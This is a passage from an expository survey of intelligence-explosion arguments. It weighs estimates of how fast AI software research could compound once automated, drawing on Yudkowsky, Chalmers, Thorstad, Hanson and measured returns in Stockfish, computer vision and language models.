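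If scaffold improvements run out quickly and new factories take years to build, the pace of self-improvement in a run that lasts months depends mostly on how fast the agency can train models.

### Shortening the training run

A laboratory that halves the computing power needed to train a model can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought uses this choice to estimate how much retraining would slow improvement once AI already does all the research.

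One estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or above ten. With retraining, the agency needs a sixth doubling to halve the length of the training run. In the continuous growth equation, this lowers the growth exponent p from 1.2 to about 1.17. If the first doubling takes a month, the formula reaches infinity after 9.2 months instead of 7.7. Retraining therefore delays the acceleration by about 20 per cent but does not stop it. Retraining matters more when the acceleration would otherwise have been extreme. If one doubling of efficiency had been enough to double the pace, the agency would now need two.

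This estimate assumes that training runs had already shortened as research sped up. Forethought also built simple spreadsheet models in which AI takes over the research suddenly, while training runs are still long and efficiency is doubling roughly once a month. The table gives the number of months from full automation until efficiency becomes infinite in these models.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
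|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining now makes the run two to three and a half times as long, because half the computing power goes to retraining instead of research and the training already done dilutes the benefit of new methods. When the first run takes 100 days, training methods are four times as efficient after 60 days, but the model's accumulated effective training has grown by only 60 per cent.

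The figures could be too low, because they are based on one continuous training run that never restarts from scratch. They could also be too high, because they leave out improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools and cheaper ways to run a finished model. A more basic problem is that reaching infinity requires ever faster training. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in earlier work on AI systems that cut their own training time, do not suggest such cuts could continue indefinitely. The paper expects training time to reach a floor, ending the singular growth early. The months in the table are therefore best read as the time until that floor, or some other limit, takes effect.

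### From human speed to machine speed

Ord expects capability to go through four phases if the generation time has a minimum and each round multiplies capability by a constant factor. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time nears its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a limit.

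Suppose human researchers double capability every 12 months. As AI takes over, each round still doubles capability but takes 30 per cent less time than the last, until rounds reach a floor of one month. The accelerating phase then consists of six rounds, lasts about 25 months and multiplies capability by 64. Over the next 25 months, at one month per round, capability multiplies by more than 33 million. Most of the gain therefore comes after rounds stop getting shorter, when growth is fastest.

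Ord calls a constant factor per round "quite plausible" but does not prove it. If each round added a fixed amount instead, capability would rise in a straight line once the generation time reached its floor. If the factor kept rising, growth would continue to accelerate at the floor, though capability could not become infinite in a finite time. Even with a constant factor, a formula that fits the start of the acceleration will fail before the acceleration ends, because the growth rate rises more and more slowly as it nears its maximum.

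The length of the machine-speed phase depends on how much capability can grow before it reaches its ceiling. In the example, the phase could last nearly three years if there is room for 40 doublings, but with room for only five, capability would level off while the rounds were still getting shorter, and the agency would never reach machine speed.

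## What better, faster and more numerous minds add to research

In the growth equation, better algorithms increase the number of researchers but not their ability. A digital agency could also change the researchers themselves by running each mind faster, giving it more computing power, or redesigning it. Human institutions have mostly had to rely on adding people because, as Yudkowsky remarks, nobody can hire a researcher with three times the cranial volume.

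In Yudkowsky's informal ranking, extra copies add the least, larger or faster minds add more, and better designs add the most. If he is right, a model that includes only extra copies will underestimate how fast the agency can improve.

### Speed against numbers

An agency with ten times as much computing power for its researchers could run ten times as many of them, or the same number ten times as fast. With λ at 0.6, ten times as many researchers make only about four times as much progress, because they repeat some of one another's work. Running the same number ten times as fast gives ten times the progress if the research consists only of thinking, because they do ten years of work in each calendar year.

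Duplicated work explains only part of the difference between adding copies and adding speed. Many discoveries have to come in order, since nobody could have invented the transistor before others had worked out electricity. Copies can explore more alternatives at each step, but only speed shortens the time the whole sequence takes. One fast mind can also do the work of ten slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the ten cannot always replace it.

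The growth exponent p depends on whether gains in A go into more copies or more speed. If every gain adds copies, p is 1 + λ − β, or 1.1 when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. If every gain goes into speed, an elasticity of 1 replaces λ, and p rises to 2 − β, or 1.5. If the first doubling takes a month, the first ten doublings take 7.5 months in total with copies and 3.3 months with speed.

No agency could put every gain into speed, because extra chips speed up a single mind, like a training run, only up to a point. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that chips had hardly become faster at strictly sequential work since 2004, and he did not expect chip speed to matter much. He thought better algorithms were more likely to speed up thought, by reducing the number of steps that must happen in order.

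Fast thinkers may also have to wait for access to instruments. Theoretical mathematicians need little besides time to think, but astronomers who thought twice as fast would, in Yudkowsky's words, be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". He argues that instruments do not hold back most fields, because most laboratories close overnight, which would make no sense if instruments were scarcer than researchers' attention. This is true at human thinking speed, but researchers who thought a thousand times faster might keep the same laboratories' instruments in constant use.

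### How well copies work together

In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how badly human brains combine their abilities. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which substantially weakens the evidence.

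Yudkowsky also believes that science gains very little from extra scientists. The world had far more of them from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970, yet he sees no more real progress in the later period. If that is because problems are getting harder or have to be solved in order, copies of an AI will face the same limits. If the cause is bureaucracy, years of schooling, or old scientists who block new ideas until they retire, the copies could escape much of it. Yudkowsky leans towards these human causes, but admits that the sociology of science is not his field.

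Copies of an AI could transfer entire skills to one another, which should raise λ. But the copies may tend to have the same ideas, which would lower it. An estimate of λ from human laboratories could therefore be too low or too high for AI researchers.

Human inefficiency also reduces the computing power an AI would need to outdo humanity at research. On Yudkowsky's rough figures for neurons, connections and firing rates, seven billion brains perform about 10^26 operations a second. But few people work on the relevant problem, and those who do also sleep, attend meetings and repeat each other's work. If, purely for illustration, one person in 10,000 works on the problem for a quarter of the day, and half of this work repeats someone else's, only about 10^21 operations a second go into new research. Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to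 compete, but he gives no estimate of his own.

### Larger minds and better designs

A processor split into ten parts that can exchange little information can do no better than the original on any problem and does much worse on many. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky would expect more from researchers with brains four times as large than from four times as many researchers, though he admits to "considerable handwaving". The evidence from humans is limited. Brain size correlates with measured intelligence at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may account for some of that correlation. Von Neumann did far more than twice as much science as an average person without having a brain twice the size.

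Some comparisons suggest that design matters more than size. Yudkowsky thinks no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output, and Tadepalli makes a similar point about first-year students and Alec Radford. Computer chess gives a more measurable example. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, was rated about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 with only 2.4 billion operations a second. The two programs never played each other, but a 500-point gap implies odds of about 18 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated player.

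Size and design can also reinforce each other. An innovation that costs $1 million and makes every process 1 per cent better is a bad purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a better algorithm is worth more to an agency that runs it on more chips. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that extra hardware alone might push some AI designs past the threshold of self-sustaining improvement, but he sees little way to estimate how likely this is.

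Human minds could clearly be better, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. But an agency can know that better designs exist without knowing how much work it will take to find them.

### The case for a fizzle

The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of choices in each. A design with 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million versions, and one with 40 has about a trillion. An agency that can only try versions one by one must square its effort to handle twice as many choices. Its return on w units of work then grows only as log(w), which is why the AI in the earlier example gained almost nothing by reinvesting its return on 1,000 units of work.

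That example covers only one batch of work. An agency that kept working would go on improving, but more and more slowly. Suppose its capability is the logarithm of all the work it has done, and it works at a speed equal to its capability. Starting from 1,000 units of past work, it needs about 78,000 units of time to double its capability, compared with 145,000 if it never reinvested. The next doubling takes about 480,000 times as long as the first.

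Chess shows why performance can grow with only the logarithm of computing power. If a program considers 30 moves in every position, it needs 30 times as much computation to look one move further ahead, and 900 times as much to look two moves further. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that found a similar pattern in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and models of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose roughly in a straight line. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that the intelligence of computers grew by the same factor.

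Straight lines of this kind are weaker evidence for a fizzle than they appear. Algorithms improved 700-fold on the GPT-2 benchmark between 2019 and 2026. If algorithmic efficiency were the logarithm of past research, that gain would have required raising the amount of past work to the 700th power, for example from ten units to 10^700. If performance is instead the logarithm of efficiency, as an Elo rating is of playing strength, a straight line means that efficiency rises as a power of the work done. Jones's equation already has that form, and r can be above or below 1 depending on the power.

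Extra computing power can also run more copies of an AI researcher, even if it makes each one only slightly smarter. Thorstad's evidence therefore counts against an intelligence explosion that depends on making individual minds larger, but much less against one that depends on more copies or better algorithms.

### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main reply to the fizzle is that natural selection improved the minds of human ancestors without needing exponentially more work for further gains. Selection has no foresight and preserves random changes that help. He argues that if such a crude process made steady gains, researchers who become better at improving themselves should do far better.

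His evidence begins with the size of human brains, which are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so the step to human intelligence did not need a hundredfold increase in hardware. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation let it do the same thinking with less, selection could have shrunk the brain and left more energy for, say, the immune system. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes cheaper, people may spend more on it in total.

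This argument does not show how large the returns were. Difficult births may have kept heads from growing further, though Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Selection also favors insight only to the extent that it leads to more offspring, and it doesn't always do so, since von Neumann, for example, had only one child.

The fossil record gives a rough timescale for the evolution of human intelligence. By Yudkowsky's dates, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each gain in intelligence had taken ten times as long as an equal gain before it, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. Nobody has shown that the two gains were equal, and Yudkowsky concedes that they are hard to quantify. He relies on a general impression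 of the evidence from tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes, which looks to him like steady or accelerating progress.

Elapsed time may also be a poor measure of selection pressure, since competition among early humans probably depended increasingly on brains. Yudkowsky answers with the mathematics of mutation. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs about 768 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 7,700 generations. If each improvement to the brain had added much less fitness than the last, evolution would soon have stalled. Yudkowsky acknowledges,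 however, that competition for mates might have given slightly cleverer individuals many more children, keeping the fitness gains large while the gains in thinking shrank.

To apply this record to AI, he supposes that a mind's own ability replaces selection as the driver of improvement. Let intelligence I equal W^n, where W is the total work of improvement so far, and let the mind add work at a rate proportional to I. Then dI/dt is proportional to I^(2 − 1/n). If intelligence rises in proportion to work, n is 1 and growth is exponential. If n is 1.25, the exponent is 1.2 and growth is faster than exponential. If n is 0.8, the exponent is 0.75 and growth is slower than exponential.

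Yudkowsky reads the record as showing linear or moderately faster than linear growth over time. Selection on brains probably intensified, so the curve would be less steep if plotted against the work done by selection instead of time. Even on his reading, the evidence puts a self-improving mind near the threshold. It is much stronger evidence against merely logarithmic growth than for self-sustaining acceleration.

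### Luck, engineering and culture

Observers can exist only where intelligence evolved, so they would see a successful history even if success had been extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky answers with a result from Hanson, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom later examined. In an illustration of the result, many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes at least ten hours on average. The few who succeed will tend to have spent similar times on each lock, even if one lock is ten times as hard as another. By analogy, evolution's least likely steps should be spread about evenly over Earth's history, so one is unlikely to have occurred in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. An earlier step, such as the origin of life, could still have been extremely unlikely.

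Even an accurate record of evolution may mislead engineers about how hard it is to increase intelligence. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are hard to come by, but people design wheels easily. Yudkowsky infers that engineers should find each stage of increasing intelligence no harder than evolution did. They might still find the early stages vastly easier and the late stages only slightly easier, so that their progress slowed where evolution's did not. Yudkowsky considers this possible but improbable, because it needs a specific irregularity that nobody has observed. However, some unevenness of this kind would be unsurprising, since computers beat the world chess champion decades before they could hold a general conversation.

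A third explanation is culture. No single brain could have put people on the Moon; it took knowledge that millions of people had pooled through speech and writing over thousands of years. On this view, humans made their great gain by crossing a threshold, when knowledge began to accumulate, and a smarter machine cannot cross it again. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed it, since they share ideas through speech while AI systems could copy complete skills. A critic could respond that the first 1 per cent of sharing may have mattered more than the other 99. Yudkowsky grants that growth records can hardly settle this, but he doubts that such a young species has already passed every important threshold.

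If culture is the better explanation, brain evolution provides less evidence about the returns to redesigning a single mind. But copies that share everything they learn would then be more valuable, so the cultural explanation does not by itself imply that the agency would improve slowly.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, does not rely on any particular record of growth. He writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

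1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. He supports the first by noting that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that engineers could in principle simulate a brain. For the second, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, as they can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm.

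The third premise is Good's argument, in which each machine creates a significantly more intelligent one until there is AI++. The argument depends on the proportionality thesis, that every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. To conclude that AI++ will come soon, Chalmers adds that these machines will run on hardware much faster than brains.

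He regards the proportionality thesis as perhaps the most promising target for critics, and later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the contributors to a journal symposium on his article had focused on it. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or because returns diminish, as in the earlier series of machines whose gains kept halving.

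Chalmers therefore offers a weaker version. The thesis need only hold for one kind of system that can keep producing its own kind, and for a limited number of steps, such as 100, if these are enough to reach AI++. It can also be about an ability other than intelligence, such as programming, if having more of that ability makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with it. Other abilities would then increase only as far as they correlate with that one.

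### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers gives only brief direct evidence for the thesis. As Thorstad quotes him, a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person, seems to produce a large difference in what they design. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer.

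Thorstad supports his scepticism with evidence that good ideas become harder to find. Adjusted for inflation, drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them. He adds that a single component that resists improvement can hold back the rest. The growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues describe stalls for the same reason.

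Rising difficulty alone does not prevent acceleration, because the research workforce grows too. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity, but his example of computer chips shows how much depends on the size of the fall. Bostrom had assumed that roughly constant research effort doubled a system's capacity every 18 months. In his model, once the system does its own research, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad replies that the research effort needed to keep up the pace of chip progress rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

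That correction has only a small effect. Over those years, effort doubled about four times, while transistor counts doubled every two years, or about 21 times. In Jones's equation, this gives an r of about 5. If λ is 1, the same growth with constant effort would have implied a growth exponent of 2, and the eighteenfold rise in effort lowers it only to about 1.8. Transistor counts do not measure intelligence, and new chips need new factories, so the figure does not carry over directly to an AI that improves its software. But it shows that ideas can become much harder to find while r stays well above 1.

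Thorstad also rejects the claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines surpass people by orders of magnitude. He holds that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which nobody has supplied. An agency that grew at a constant rate would not fit this description, but its intelligence could still grow very quickly.

### Trends and their causes

Hanson distrusts forecasts that depend on causes nobody has measured. He prefers the "outside view", which predicts from similar past cases instead of from the details of the present one. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson counted perhaps four earlier jumps to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he estimated that the next jump would take a few years at most, after which the doubling time would be a week to a month.

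Yudkowsky answers with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a past trend may not hold once its causes change. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit this by tolerating more inflation, employers and workers came to expect it, and the relationship shifted. Similarly, the steady doubling of transistor counts came from human engineers whose brains always ran at the same speed. If they had thought a million times faster, a year of thinking would have taken 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why the next generation of chips should still have taken 18 months.

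Hanson responds that inventing new mechanisms is far too easy, so forecasters should first test them where data are plentiful. He built his model of a machine economy around copies of human minds because people know a good deal about how such minds work. The model leaves out faster and better minds, but he told Yudkowsky that he did not think their effects negligible. Yudkowsky maintains that the omission makes the forecast predictably too low. He adds that people who take the outside view choose different comparisons. Kurzweil compares the coming change with the past progress of computer chips, Hanson with the arrival of farming and industry, and another writer with prophecies of a new world, none of which came true.

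The Lucas critique is a good reason to expect old trends to break when machines take over research, but it gives no estimate of how far growth would depart from them. To estimate that, Yudkowsky would need to know the returns on each kind of improvement, and he concedes that limited data make models of those returns hard to fit. Hanson has numbers, but they come from about four transitions, none of which involved researchers that anyone could copy or speed up.

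## How much research effort improves AI software

The history of software offers more data on returns than Hanson's four transitions do. Engineers have measured for decades how much computing power chess programs, image classifiers and equation solvers need, and catalogues of papers show roughly how many people worked on them. Economists use these records to estimate the returns ratio r. In the simple model, automated software research accelerates at fixed computing power when r is above 1.

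### Working out r from a record of progress

An estimate needs two series of figures, one for efficiency and one for the research that produced it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines r as the number of times software doubles each time the cumulative research behind it doubles. An invented field might have this record:

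| End of year | Researcher-years worked so far | Efficiency | Doublings of efficiency since the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 100 | 1 | – |
| 2019 | 200 | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| 2022 | 400 | 6.5 | 1.38 |
| 2025 | 800 | 16 | 1.30 |

Research doubled three times and efficiency doubled four times, so r is 4/3, or about 1.33. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 68 per cent more work than the one before. If AI systems did the work, each doubling of efficiency would also double the workforce, so the next doubling would take 16 per cent less time.

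If research and efficiency both grow at steady rates, dividing one growth rate by the other gives the same answer. But we can learn only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth. The invented record fits a λ of 1 and a β of 0.75 as well as it fits a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.3. If a field suddenly doubled its staff, the rate of progress would double under the first pair but rise by only 32 per cent under the second. Growth after automation would also be faster under the first pair.

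The estimate of r also depends on how much earlier research is counted. Suppose the field had drawn on 300 researcher-years of earlier work in a neighbouring subject. The cumulative total would then have risen from 400 to 1,100, or about one and a half doublings, and r would be 2.7 instead of 1.33.

### What the measurements show

The best-known estimates for other industries come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured the efficiency of the whole US economy by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Assuming a λ of 1, they found an r of about 0.32, which means each doubling of productivity takes nearly nine times as much research as the one before. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that industries from farming to semiconductors need ever more research to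 grow at a steady rate.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the US figures for 1948 to 2014. They estimated r at about 0.25 but could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13), so any claim that research drove US productivity needs other evidence. The number of researchers and productivity rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β.

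Economy-wide productivity is also very different from the efficiency of a computer program. Transistor counts gave an r of about 5 in the earlier calculation, so estimates of r differ more than tenfold depending on how progress is measured. The software fields are a closer match for an AI that improves its own software.

Among these, Erdil and colleagues had the best data for Stockfish, a free and frequently updated chess program. They converted its gains in Elo rating between 2013 and 2024 into gains in efficiency, at about 99 points per doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network where developers test changes. With 255 measurements, they could estimate the two exponents separately, at 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. This gives an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, and a 90 per cent interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.1. In this case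 the input did have a detectable effect on progress (p = 0.004).

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its testing by 23 per cent, so simply dividing the two would give an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. Division is misleading when a field is not yet growing steadily. If a field's staff never grew, for example, efficiency would still rise for a while, and dividing by zero growth would make the returns look infinite.

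For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the average pace of progress. They measured research by the number of people who had published on the subject. The third column below follows from their growth rates.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Number of authors doubled every | Median r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
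| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

For reinforcement learning, efficiency here means needing fewer training examples rather than less computing power. SAT solvers are programs that look for values to make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources under fixed rules.

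All four median estimates of r are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The analysis gives more than a 75 per cent chance that r is above 1 in computer vision and reinforcement learning, but only a little better than an even chance in linear programming. The SAT result is weaker than its interval suggests, because its doubling time comes from combining a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling for chips.

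One observation cannot determine several unknown quantities, so these results depend on prior assumptions. Erdil and colleagues began with a wide range for r, from about 0.03 to 37, but they also assumed that efficiency and research typically grow exponentially together, and this assumption narrows the range considerably. They warn that the intervals understate the real uncertainty because one observation cannot show whether Jones's equation fits the field.

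Forethought gives the most weight to computer vision because it is the closest of these fields to modern AI, and concludes that r is probably above 1. It also reports that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suggested a value at least as high for language models. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses a default r of 1.25 (λ/β, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32) and allows for about a tenfold uncertainty in β.

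Over ten doublings, the gap between these values again matters less than the starting speed. If the first doubling takes a month, all ten take about 13 months with the Stockfish exponents and about 8 months with the defaults in *GATE*. If the first takes six months, roughly the pace Forethought estimates for AI software today, all ten take 6.6 years and 3.9 years respectively. Forethought guesses that full automation would initially cut the doubling time to a month or two, but it calls this speculation, and no estimate of r can confirm it.

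### How fast AI algorithms are improving

Language models are the most relevant case, and estimates of their algorithmic progress range from about 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing power needed to pretrain a model to a given level fell to about a third each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Parker Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) put the gain from all stages of development at 3.5-fold a year, and *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (Ho, 2026) put it at 10-fold. The 700-fold fall since 2019 in the training needed to match GPT-2 averages about 2.5-fold a year.

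Part of the disagreement is about which improvements to count. Estimates for pretraining leave out fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolds. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind often improved a model in a particular domain as much as using five times the training computation would, and occasionally as much as using 100 times would.

The rate of improvement also depends on the task. OpenAI found that the computation needed to train a system to a given level of performance halved every 16 months in image recognition, every four months in the board game Go, and every 25 days in the video game Dota, though the last two figures cover short periods. In a wider survey of algorithms, nearly half of the families studied had hardly improved in decades, even on very large problems.

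Falling prices can exaggerate progress in software. The cost of running a language model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, or fallen about 10-fold a year. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins account for some of that fall, though Forethought thinks software accounts for most of it. Forethought chooses a rate between this one and the slower one for pretraining, a doubling every six months, or fourfold a year.

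Algorithmic progress is hardest to measure for the newest models. Analysts usually calculate it as the improvement that growth in computing power does not explain, so they need to know how much computing power each model used. Cunningham and colleagues find that public estimates of this are uncertain for models released since 2024. If an analyst assumes that a new model used half as much computing power as it did, its algorithms will look twice as efficient as they are.

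The table shows the r that each rate would imply under steady growth if total research effort doubled or tripled every year. The first two rows come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which measured pretraining progress separately for small and large models.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
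|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| Matching GPT-2 | 2.5-fold | 1.35 | 0.85 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, all stages | 3.5-fold | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| Forethought, blended | 4-fold | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| Ho, all stages | 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.10 |

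Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold rate for both efficiency and effort, which puts r at 1. They base the effort figure on staff numbers at leading laboratories, which have grown two- to threefold a year, and on the world's stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Even if the effort figure were exact, r could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5, given the 95 per cent interval for pretraining progress of a doubling every 5 to 14 months.

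The estimate may also be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If this counted as research effort, effort would be growing faster than threefold, which would lower r unless algorithmic progress had also sped up to match. Cunningham and colleagues leave this computing power out because they do not know how much laboratories spend on it and their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024.

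### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues' results raise a more serious problem than the width of the range. If algorithms improve faster for large models than for small ones, some apparent software gains may depend on having more computing power. An agency with a fixed stock of chips could not count on repeating those gains.

Most estimates assume that a model's capability C depends on effective compute, here A multiplied by training computation T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

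C = min(A, T) · T

Here better algorithms help only while A is below T. If T is 100 units, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 200 adds nothing until the agency obtains more computing power.

The usual method of measurement would give the wrong answer in such a world. Suppose the good algorithms already exist, so that A is always above T, and a laboratory increases its training computation tenfold. Capability then rises 100-fold. An analyst who divides capability by computation would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody discovered anything. The r calculated from that record could be well above 1, though the true return to further software research at fixed computing power would be zero.

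Real algorithms presumably lie between the two formulas, because some discoveries help at every scale and others help only in large training runs. With effort tripling every year, the small-scale rate gives an r of 0.37 and the frontier rate gives 0.83. Neither figure quite fits an agency with a large but fixed stock of chips, because the frontier moved to larger scales throughout the period.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but explain it differently. Laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected their computing power to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that would make the most of a fixed amount of computing power, and they could not have tested methods that needed far more than they had. An agency with a fixed supply of chips would look for different methods, as university laboratories with small budgets already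 do to some extent.

The GPT-2 record gives this reply some support. GPT-2 is small by current standards, yet the training needed to match it has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the 1.5-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure different things. Matching an old model with less training is also easier than improving on the best one. The record suggests that substantial gains are possible without larger training runs, but not that they would come as fast as gains at the frontier have.

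### Counting the research

Even with perfect efficiency figures, r would depend on what counts as research. Erdil and colleagues point out that an economist studying chess software could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, a narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a small base, and so gives a lower r. Bloom and colleagues had the same problem when they considered studying the falling price of light. They gave up because they could not combine the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had lowered the price into a single measure.

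In principle, the data can show which count of research effort is best, since the right one should predict progress better than no count at all. Erdil and colleagues found that this test often fails in practice. It succeeded for Stockfish, but people may have worked harder on the program when it looked promising, so progress may also have caused effort. The usual remedy is to find something that affected progress only through effort. They found nothing suitable, and they think their estimate could be too high or too low.

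Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring research effort at AI laboratories by adding up spending on staff, experiments and AI assistants, then correcting for price changes. Laboratories have not published the figures needed to do this. Public headcounts include salespeople and managers, and no standard price index covers both salaries, which rise slowly, and computing power, whose price falls quickly.

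### Gains in what models can do

Most efficiency figures measure the resources needed to match an earlier model's performance. Forethought argues that they leave out most of recent progress, because new abilities have done more to make AI useful than performing old ones more efficiently. For example, fine-tuning on people's judgements turned models that only continued a text into assistants that answer questions. Including such gains would show faster software progress for the same research effort, and so a higher r.

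Forethought proposes counting an improvement in an AI's ability as one doubling of software if it raises the AI's total output of thinking as much as doubling its efficiency would. This gives software progress in the growth equation a definite meaning, but nobody has yet measured progress this way. Only gains in the narrow capabilities that help with research would speed up an agency's improvement.

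Tadepalli's objection about training and running costs applies here too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which A measures how cheaply an AI researcher runs, whereas the computer vision result concerns the cost of training. Forethought answers that an agency can use cheaper training to build a larger and more capable model, and that the two costs have probably fallen at similar rates. In image recognition, running costs halved about every 15 months and training costs about every 16 months. For language models, the evidence on running costs comes mainly from prices.

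### From human researchers to AI researchers

Every estimate of r so far comes from human work. To apply it to an AI agency, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human work, AI work and experiments all add to a single total of research effort, and that ideas become harder to find at the same rate whether people or AIs are looking for them. Ideas probably will become harder for AIs to find too, as Thorstad argued, but λ may be higher or lower for copies of one AI than for people.

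In an experiment, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made steady progress on this task, at about $2,500 in labour for each 1 per cent gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns therefore fell much faster for the agents than for people, though the data on the agents' diminishing returns come from a single run.

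Forethought's argument concerns a later stage, when AI can do every research task at least as well as people. An agent that runs out of ideas after spending a few thousand dollars has not reached that stage, so its results do not contradict a high r for one that has. But they show that laboratories cannot assume AI systems that automate only the easier parts of research will get the same returns as human researchers.

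### Credit for computing power

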